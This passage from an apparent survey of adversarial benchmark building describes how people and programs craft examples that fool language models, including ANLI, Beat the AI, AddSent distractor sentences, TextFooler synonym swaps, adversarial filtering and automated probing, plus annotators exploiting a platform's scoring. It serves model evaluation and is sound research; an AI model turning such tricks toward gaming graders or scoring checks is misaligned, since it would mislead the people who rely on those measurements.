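| RoBERTa (opponent in round 3) | also round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 |
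| RoBERTa | also round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| XLNet | same as the row above | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |

Each opponent scored very low on its own round because the test sets contain only examples that fooled it. BERT did worse than guessing on rounds 2 and 3, even though workers wrote those examples to fool RoBERTa, so the two models share many weaknesses. But XLNet, a model of similar age that was never an opponent, beat RoBERTa on both rounds despite doing worse on SNLI. The test sets are therefore somewhat harder for the type of model that workers had to fool.

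Training on a round's examples raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test by about 25 points in rounds 2 and 3, and barely changed its SNLI score. Part of the gain may come from new artifacts. A RoBERTa trained on the same data but given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, about two points below the version that was also given the passages. These artifacts differ from those in SNLI and MultiNLI, because a hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets did no better than guessing. The researchers say the gap is small because the test examples are very hard. They add that the training data must contain useful information, since a RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI. BERT needed nearly six times as many ordinary examples to do as well.

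The workers' methods changed over the rounds. An expert labelled 500 examples from each round. Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, featured in 38% of them in round 1 but only 10% in round 3, while the share that needed outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. On a separate set of stress tests, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data improved numerical reasoning the most, raising its score from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its scores on negation and word overlap changed by less than a point.

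### Newer models on the same test

Round 3 was still difficult for large models in 2024. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six base models (models without chat training) in *Lost in Inference* (2024), and none got more than 70% right. The largest was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters.

*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026) reports round 3 scores for six open chat models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, their macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.8. The 2019 RoBERTa got 44.4% right after training on over 160,000 ANLI examples, so even the weakest newer model roughly matched it without that training. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 73.9% for its model on all three rounds together,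 which include the easier first round.

ANLI is therefore still hard for small and medium-sized models. These results do not show how hard it is for the strongest chatbots of 2026, and developers rarely publish ANLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, as of 2024, GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported a result on any NLI benchmark.

Some of the remaining errors may not be the model's fault. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama's errors on MultiNLI, and every one depended on an ambiguity that people might also resolve differently. They did not repeat this for ANLI, where the expert who labelled the examples had flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Disputed labels at that rate would explain only a small part of a 30-point shortfall.

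Leaked test data could instead make scores too high. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) cites earlier reports of overlap between ANLI and the training data of language models. Madaan and colleagues found that almost every ANLI example shares a run of eight tokens (words or word pieces) with their models' training data, probably because the passages come from public sources. They saw no convincing sign that this overlap raised the models' scores.

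### A weak, a middling and a strong opponent

ANLI changed the model that writers tried to fool, its training data and the passages from round to round, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the model. To isolate it, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, ran the same question-writing task separately with three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (an older and weaker network), BERT and RoBERTa. Workers wrote a question about a Wikipedia passage and marked the answer. The model's answer counted as correct if its F1 score against the worker's was above 40%, so "New York City" would be accepted for "New York". Only questions the model got wrong went into the dataset.

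| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Questions that at least one of three other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the final test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Workers earned two dollars for a task of up to five successful questions. The 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each, including the checks and worker training.

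Workers wrote fewer simple questions when trying to fool any of the three models. In a sample from SQuAD, the passage stated 57% of the answers in nearly the same words as the question, compared with 8% in the BiDAF set. Stronger models led workers to write questions that required more outside knowledge and combined more pieces of information. Each model's particular weaknesses also affected which questions workers wrote. Questions that compare two things made up 11% of the BiDAF set but only 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at them.

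To see how useful the three sets were for training, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each and compared them with a copy trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions. The table gives F1 scores. Natural Questions is a dataset of real search queries, collected without a model in the loop.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | Natural Questions |
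|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

A project doesn't need the newest model to collect useful examples. The questions written against the weakest model were the best training data overall. They gave nearly all the improvement on the RoBERTa set and lowered the SQuAD score by only 2.8 points, while the questions written against RoBERTa lowered it by 10.7.

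The ranking changed when the researchers added each set to the full SQuAD training data. The questions written against RoBERTa then gave the best score on the RoBERTa set (45.9, compared with 42.4 for the BiDAF questions), and none of the additions lowered the SQuAD score. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the hardest questions overfits to them and that ordinary questions prevent this. A later randomised study of question answering found that training on questions written against a model can transfer poorly to other tests.

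Some of the collected failures were specific to one training run. When the researchers retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with a different random seed, it answered 16% of the RoBERTa test questions exactly right, although the original copy had failed all of them. For BERT, the figure was 19%. This supports ANLI's use of several copies, because workers who write questions against a single model collect some errors that a retrained copy would not make.

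Beat the AI also remains difficult for small models. The six models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2026 had F1 scores of 38 to 56 with no worked examples in the prompt and 58 to 69 with up to 56 short ones. Much of that gain probably comes from the models learning the expected answer format, because F1 penalises a chatbot for replying with a full sentence.

### Dynabench and the case for moving benchmarks

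Each of these projects built its own website, recruited its own workers and ran its own models. Kiela and colleagues launched Dynabench as a single public platform for this work, with the ANLI and Beat the AI datasets as its first rounds. Visitors could type an example in a web browser, get the model's answer immediately and see which words had most affected it. Other people then checked the examples the model got wrong. The platform covered NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech, and researchers could also use it to collect examples from paid workers.

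They argued mainly that fixed benchmarks stop being useful too quickly. Models matched human performance on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, within about a year, yet still failed on simple challenge examples. If people collect a new round of examples whenever models catch up, the benchmark stays useful. The fooling rate then also measures progress, because a better model should be harder to fool.

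Kiela and colleagues define the confirmed error rate as confirmed errors divided by all examples, and report a rate of 33.2% for NLI. But 169,265 of their 170,294 NLI examples are from ANLI, whose overall rate was 9.5%. Even if every example from outside ANLI had fooled the model, the total rate could not exceed about 10%, so the 33.2% must describe a narrower set of examples. Error rates also depend on the writers' skill and the rules of the task, and Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing them across tasks.

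They put the cost of each checked example at about $0.50 in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and close to $1.00 in ANLI, and expect the price to rise as models improve. They argue that examples which stay useful for longer could still be good value. They answer the objection that scores on a changing benchmark are not comparable by pointing out that machine translation contests already use new test sets each year. They recommend testing on every earlier round as well as the latest, to catch any old weakness that returns. They concede that no one can choose examples with future models in mind.

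MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, took over the platform in 2022. The platform later hosted a contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Moving benchmarks did not replace fixed ones. Kiela and colleagues had begun a fourth round of NLI, but the 2024 and 2026 studies described above still used the three rounds from 2019, so in practice ANLI became a fixed benchmark that lasted unusually long. Kiela and colleagues had predicted that the difficulty of comparing results would probably be the main obstacle to adoption of moving benchmarks.

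### Choices in designing a loop

Crowdworkers are cheap and bring many different ideas, and ANLI showed that people without special training can fool strong models. Experts are a better choice when the labels are difficult or simple tricks no longer fool the model. For Dynabench's hate speech task, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers because online hate is complex.

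The work is slow even for experts. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe being annotators in a Dynabench contest. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote 100 questions, and the platform counted 47 as fooling the model. Working alone, they needed almost 26 minutes per success. In *Beat the AI*, workers took about 11 minutes to write up to five successful questions against RoBERTa. The 2022 annotators faced a stronger model and took more care, so the two figures do not directly compare experts with crowdworkers.

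The annotators found that practice helped. Their success rate when working alone rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth. Working together did not save labour, since pairs spent a combined 46 minutes on each success and groups of three spent 74. They still recommend pairs because the work was less tedious. They also did better on familiar subjects, succeeding on all four science questions but only 8 of 23 sports questions. They advise keeping a list of tricks that work.

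When asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the shared title gave the wrong answer an F1 of 0.8, twice the threshold, so the platform marked it as correct. By the annotators' count, the platform missed ten real failures and credited two false ones, so the true number of questions that fooled the model was 55. The annotators also exploited the scoring by asking for the "full" location of a story, because the model preferred short answers. These questions revealed a real habit of the model, but a repair based on them might teach it little beyond giving longer answers.

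A project must also decide whether to require that every example fool the model or only reward writers when one does. Beat the AI kept only questions the model got wrong, which suited its comparison of opponent models. ANLI paid a bonus for confirmed failures and kept unsuccessful attempts as training data. This wastes less work and mixes easier examples with the hard ones, which matters because Beat the AI's questions worked best alongside ordinary ones. Under either rule, a project should pay for a failure only after checking that the model was wrong, because otherwise writers can earn the money most easily by mislabeling examples.

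Strong pressure to fool the model also leads people to write strange questions. One of the 2022 questions begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". The annotators suggest that platforms score questions for naturalness. For Dynabench's sentiment task, the organisers compared workers who wrote sentences from scratch with workers who edited a real review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences were more varied, and starting from real text should also help keep them natural.

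Using the same model throughout is simpler and makes results comparable, but workers may keep finding the same weakness. Updating the model directs them to whatever weaknesses remain. In ANLI, training on examples from later rounds helped more than training on the same number from earlier rounds. However, each round requires a new model, and workers usually need more time to find each failure. ANLI stopped after three rounds, and a later study ran twenty to see what repeated updating achieves.

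A smaller trade-off is how many examples to write per passage. ANLI has about 16, and Beat the AI's training sets have about 4. Writing several saves writers reading time, and when a passage has hypotheses with different labels, a model cannot predict the label from the passage alone. But examples about the same passage are less varied, and a project has to put them all in the same split, or the model will be tested on passages it saw in training. Neither project measured which number works best.

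A bigger risk is tying the examples too closely to one model. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites SWAG, a commonsense test whose builders used models to select difficult items. Most models did poorly on it when it came out, but BERT soon solved it. Having people write examples against several types of model reduces this risk, as Dynabench planned for its fourth NLI round.

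### Experts and public contests against frontier models

As chatbots improved, ordinary workers could no longer reliably find hard questions, so projects turned to specialists. For Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions with short, checkable answers. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly researchers and people with advanced degrees.

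Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and a panel of leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Specialists then reviewed and refined the questions, and the organisers selected the final set, which now has 2,500 questions.

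The project kept the live model and the human check but dropped the retraining and the later rounds. Most of its questions can be answered only by specialists in the right field, which changes what "answerable by people" means and makes checking harder. Accepting only questions that every model fails also favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a correct response to one of these is marked as a failure. On release, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 under 10%, but these scores are weak evidence of the two models' general ability because the project had used both to select the questions.

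Humanity's First Exam used a looser screen, requiring only one model to fail each question, which let in easy questions that most models get right. When Kelly and colleagues launched the exam in November 2026, Google announced a hackathon on Kaggle, its platform for data science competitions, to test the reliability of language models. An open contest can draw ideas from far more people than a research team can, but someone still has to check the entries.

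## Generating hard examples by machine

A program can find hard examples much faster than a person can, by generating many candidates, running the model on them and keeping the ones the model gets wrong. But to detect a wrong answer, the program needs the correct one, even though no person wrote the example. Some methods avoid this problem by editing an existing example in ways that should not change its answer. Others use a real piece of text as the correct answer and generate only the wrong answers. The newest methods use a language model to work out the correct answer.

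### Misleading sentences

Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made these sentences with a procedure called AddSent. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

1. Change the question's meaning, so that the new sentence cannot contradict the real answer. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. This gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
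2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The program has one ready for each of 26 types, and here it picks "Central Park".
3. Turn the question and fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer. Then run the model with each remaining sentence and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

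Given a passage about American football, a version of BiDAF correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After AddSent added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, 12 of which they had not used while developing the method. They also tested people, and ran a simpler version of the method that adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model. The table gives average F1 scores.

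| Passage | 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The worst of up to five added sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The random version gives a fairer comparison of people and models, because keeping the worst of several answers turns ordinary slips into failures. This effect explains most of the 13 points that people lose in the last row. With a random sentence, people lose 3.4 points and the models lose 29. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, their wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

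Another version, AddAny, ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time, choosing from 20 other common words and the words of the question. Each time it keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected score. AddAny reduced the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but the resulting gibberish was much less effective on models it wasn't built against. Word strings built against one network cut its F1 to 7.6, while the other three models still scored between 54 and 61 on them. AddSent's grammatical sentences worked nearly as well on other models as on their target, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness.

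Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, which occurs when a model treats two sentences as equivalent although a small difference has changed the meaning. AddSent tests for only one form of it, because it uses a fixed set of fake answers and always puts the added sentence at the end of the passage. When they trained BiDAF on such sentences, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 after they moved the added sentence to the start and changed the fake answers. AddSent also tends to miss errors on short questions, because changing one word of a short question can make the added sentence irrelevant.

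Language models can now write the kind of misleading sentences that AddSent produced with rules and crowdworkers. *Power in Numbers* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few handwritten examples and had it write five misleading sentences for each SQuAD question. A final check rejected any response that had the wrong number of sentences or included the correct answer, which left about 85% of the evaluation questions. That check would not catch a sentence that makes a second answer correct.

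### Swapping words for synonyms

A model can also have the opposite fault and change its answer when the meaning has stayed the same. TextFooler, a program by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, looks for this by replacing words with near-synonyms. It needs the model's answers and confidence scores but no access to its internals. For each example, it does the following:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. A word's importance is I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w), where F is that confidence and X is the text. If the deletion changes the model's answer, the program also adds the rise in confidence for the new answer.
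2. Rank the words by importance, leaving out common function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, find up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together). Keep those with a similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the text, and use a separate model to discard any version whose meaning has moved too far.
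5. Run the target model on the remaining versions. If any of them changes its answer, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers its confidence most and go on to the next word.

For example, TextFooler reversed a model's classification of a film review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The table shows its results against BERT, with accuracy and the share of words changed given as percentages.

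| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDb) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

The SNLI texts average eight words, so changing 18.5% of a text means changing one or two words. Most of the effect comes from choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same proportion of words at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the review sentences and 59.2% of the SNLI examples right.

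These failures are less general than they appear in the table. Two older networks correctly classified about 85% of the IMDb reviews that had fooled BERT, close to their usual 89% to 90%. On SNLI, two other models got only 55% to 58% right, but some of those examples may have had the wrong label. Human judges gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI. In NLI, even a mild substitution can change the correct answer. For example, a premise may entail "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Training BERT on TextFooler's examples gave little protection, since a new attack still cut its accuracy to 18.7% on film reviews and 8.3% on SNLI.

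TextFooler only makes small changes to existing examples, so it cannot find weaknesses that only a new topic or a different sentence structure would expose. It also discards edits that change the meaning, so it never tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. A model that ignores negation could therefore pass.

### Filtering a pool of candidates

Adversarial filtering selects hard examples from a large pool. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it in *SWAG* to make multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings come from real video captions. People would have left artifacts if they had written the wrong endings, so a small language model wrote 1,023 candidates for each question. The following loop then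 chose among them.

```
give each question its real ending and 9 machine-written ones
repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling:
    split the questions at random: 80% for training, 20% for testing
    train a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones
    for each question in the testing part:
        find the machine-written endings that the classifier
            rates as less likely to be real than the real one
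        replace 2 of these easy endings with unused candidates
            that the classifier rates higher
```

The random split changes on every pass, so the loop gradually makes the whole dataset hard, including the part that later models will train on. Zellers and colleagues used a classifier that used only features of style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Workers then compared the real ending with five generated ones and removed gibberish. People scored 88% on the final questions, and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

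BERT reached 86% on SWAG within months of its release. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why by hiding parts of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on complete questions and 74.8% when given only the four endings. With the context hidden and the words of each ending shuffled, it still scored 60.4%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text, which doesn't require understanding the scene.

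The problem was the program that wrote the endings. When the researchers ran the loop again with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on the old endings never fell below about 75%, because too few of them were convincing. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model from OpenAI, its accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers therefore built HellaSwag using GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from the how-to website WikiHow.

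The loop was less effective with longer endings. For WikiHow, it reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, because a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. Those mistakes also help people, who scored 93.5% on two-sentence WikiHow endings but only 60% on the shorter video captions, where many of the endings meant to be wrong were plausible. Replacing such endings over several rounds raised the human score on captions to 94%.

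On the finished dataset of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% in 2019 and BERT-Large 47.3%. No other model did better, even though the researchers used only BERT as the filter. How hard the questions are depends on how strong the filter is compared with the model being tested. When the researchers filtered the WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63% on them.

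Filtering also works on finished datasets, with no need to generate anything. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper algorithm for this called AFLite. It fine-tunes a large model once on a small part of the data, uses that model to convert every other example into a list of numbers, and then trains only simple classifiers on those numbers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. The loop is:

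```
while the dataset has more than n examples:
    repeat m times:
        train a simple classifier on t randomly chosen examples
        let it predict the label of every other example
    give each example a score: correct predictions / all predictions
    remove up to k examples with the highest scores, if above a threshold
    stop if this removed fewer than k
```

If an example scores near 1, a simple classifier almost always labels it correctly without having trained on it, which suggests that the label can be predicted from an artifact. Removing such examples from SNLI cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the filtered data fell from 92% to 62%.

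Le Bras and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on the filtered data relies less on shortcuts. They used the HANS examples on which a word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. To control for the smaller amount of training data, they also trained a model on a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
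|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random third | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered third | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Models trained on the filtered third of SNLI scored higher than models trained on the full dataset in all three HANS categories, although the constituent score varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 15 points). The paper concludes that filtering makes models generalise substantially better, but the evidence comes mainly from HANS. On seven other outside measures, the scores from filtered and full training data differed by less than three points, and the filtered data gave the lower score on three of them.

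AFLite can remove artifacts that no researcher has thought of, which is an advantage over handwritten tests like HANS. But it cannot find a weakness that no example in its pool tests, and it doesn't show why the remaining examples are hard, so some of them may just be mislabeled.

### A language model and a person working together

Large language models can write new examples on almost any subject, but many are invalid. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) therefore presents AdaTest, a tool that has a person judge the examples a language model writes.

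In AdaTest, the user starts with a few tests on a topic, which can be tests the target model passes. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, placing those closest to failure last, where they have more influence. GPT-3 then writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs these through the target model and sorts them by how badly the model did, so the user reads only the top few. The user accepts the valid tests and groups them into subtopics, and AdaTest draws on them for the next prompt.

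One user gradually led Microsoft's sentiment system into a mistake this way. The system gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive, but over the next suggestions the chance rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 60% for a similar remark about Thai escargot, and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The tool also found problems that CheckList had missed. Starting from the simple fairness tests that the commercial systems had passed, it soon produced "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's system rated as negative.

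Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with experience in machine learning. The participants had eight minutes for each task and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a content moderation system would rate as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface like Dynabench's. The second figure may be too high, because everyone used the Dynabench-style interface first and so had practised before they used AdaTest.

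The tool is limited by what its user can judge. In the political study, reviewers confirmed people's tests twice as often when those people wrote from their own political perspective as when they wrote from the opposing one. The user also chooses where to look, so subjects that no one thinks of may go untested. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, which helps with both problems by suggesting new topics in a separate panel and letting users mark a result as "Not sure". In an example audit of a sentiment model, four of six tests about sanitation jobs showed that the model treated the occupations themselves as negative.

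### Letting a program run the whole search

If a language model also checks the answers, the search can run without a person. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to make old benchmarks harder. For each question, GPT-4o describes the ability being tested, then writes five new versions and checks that each has a correct answer and tests the same ability. The program runs the valid versions on three models drawn from a pool of six and averages how badly they do. The three hardest versions serve as examples for the next round, and after three rounds the hardest one replaces the original question.

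The pool was made up of small open models with one to seven billion parameters. Their average accuracy fell from 71% to 38% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 56% to 33% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Using one model for feedback instead of three produced smaller drops, to 47% on GSM8K and 40% on CommonsenseQA. Three experts checked 100 of the new mathematics questions and judged 96 correct, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the drop.

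The final test evaluated the same six models that were used to help select the questions. There are no results for other models, so it is unclear whether the questions expose general weaknesses.

ArenaBencher's updates made the benchmarks worse at separating strong models from weak ones, although its abstract says they made them better. The paper measures "separability", the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and "fairness", which is high when all models fail about equally often. As defined, the two always add up to 100%, so an update cannot improve both. Fairness rose and separability fell on all three benchmarks tested. The updated GSM8K is harder than the original but separates the six models slightly less well.

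ArenaBencher rewrites questions one by one without looking for patterns in the failures. Finding these patterns is the main goal of *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its program starts with questions from existing benchmarks and generates new ones in two ways. In a "macro" step, the program groups the questions it has already tried, shows the writing model a typical one from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. A "micro" step makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or an attribute, to see whether the same error recurs. The writing model, usually GPT-5.2, can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer.

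The program arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question attached to the one it came from, and has to decide where to grow the tree next. It gives each question v, attached to an earlier question u, the score

E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

N is the number of times the program has expanded a question or anything below it, and E is the number of resulting questions the model got wrong. The first term is larger where the model often fails, and the second is larger where the program has explored little. The constant β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose β is 1 and u has 12 expansions. A branch with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The program therefore explores the second branch, because two tries are too few to rule it out. It uses the same kind of score to choose between macro and micro steps.

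After 100 tests per benchmark, a language model describes each error, and the program groups the failed questions by the combined text of the question and the error description. Grouping them by subject would put all the chemistry questions together, whatever had gone wrong in each. The program then takes a few typical failures and some from the edge of each group, and pairs each edge case with a similar question that the tested model got right. A language model uses these examples to write a short description of the failure and its limits.

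Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. On the generated questions, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 36% to 46% of the time. ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure than the original benchmarks did. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found ten groups of failures, compared with four from the existing questions. But for the five models with published figures, between a third and a half of the failures did not fit into any group.

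In a comparison of OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. The groups for GPT-5.2 were more specialised, and one concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a spectroscopy technique.

These error rates depend on which model writes the questions. The table shows average error rates, in percent, on four benchmarks when two other models write the questions.

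| Writer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 31 | 32 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 56 | 46 | 61 |

Llama 3.3 is the weaker writer, yet its questions seem harder for every model, possibly because more of its reference answers are wrong. Human reviewers found about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct. The other 6% affect the results of strong models more, because those models have fewer real failures.

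With GPT-5.2 as the writer, each test cost between 5 and 10 cents on average, including the checks, compared with about a dollar for a checked example in ANLI. Running 500 tests on one model therefore cost less than $50. If a model fails 29% of the tests, finding each failure costs up to about 35 cents.

Huang and colleagues also used the failures to retrain two models. To preserve each model's existing abilities, they mixed questions it had got wrong with others it had got right, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. Scores on other error-prone questions found by ProbeLLM rose until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples. With more examples, scores dipped slightly, perhaps because many of the extra failures were near-copies of each other. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. The best size probably depends on how varied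 the failures are, so 150 to 200 examples is only a reasonable starting point for a similar project.

ProbeLLM works only on questions with a definite answer that a program can check, so it would not detect tactless advice or a chatbot's gradual loss of track in a long conversation. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, judged the responses and described the errors. If GPT-5.2 has a fact wrong and a web search or calculation does not correct it, it will mark other models' correct answers wrong and accept answers that contain the same error.

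## Checking that the failures are real

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, either one may be wrong. The model's apparent failures therefore include questions whose reference answers are wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the failures than of the original dataset. A developer who doesn't check for them may report weaknesses that do not exist, or train a model to repeat the errors.

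### Why selecting failures concentrates label errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 3% of them have wrong reference answers (label noise), and the model truly solves 95%. Of the 970 questions with correct references, the model gets about 48.5 wrong. It also solves about 28.5 of the other 30, but the scoring program marks those correct answers as failures. That makes 77 recorded failures, and 37% of them are label errors.

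In general, if e is the share of wrong references and s is the share of questions the model truly solves, the share of false failures is

e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

This leaves out the one or two questions on which both the model and the reference are wrong. With e at 3%, a better model gives these results:

| Model truly solves | Real failures | False failures | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
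| 80% | 194 | 24 | 11% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% |
| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 29.7 | 75% |

Half of the failures are false when the model's error rate equals the answer key's. This holds if the model does equally well on questions with right and wrong references. If wrong references cluster on hard questions, the false share will be somewhat lower.

Requiring several models to fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, makes the problem worse, because few sound questions pass such a screen while wrongly labelled ones pass easily. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and its contributors report roughly 70,000 attempts, from which 13,000 questions passed. If just 5% of the attempts had wrong reference answers and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000,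 or 27%, and human reviewers would then have to find them.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Programs that alter existing examples can produce false failures even when the original label was right. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that a program could "fool" any sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful" if nobody checked whether the label still applied. They argue that only people can judge this. Even fluency was difficult to check automatically. When they tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable English, it rated jumbled words as very acceptable.

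In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler, the program that swaps words for near-synonyms. In one film review, it changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The edit counted as a success because the model's answer changed from positive to negative. When people rated whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, the average was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to "not sure". In half the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

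The researchers then built a stricter version. They raised the required word and sentence similarity to levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT, in percent.

| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
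| Film review sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

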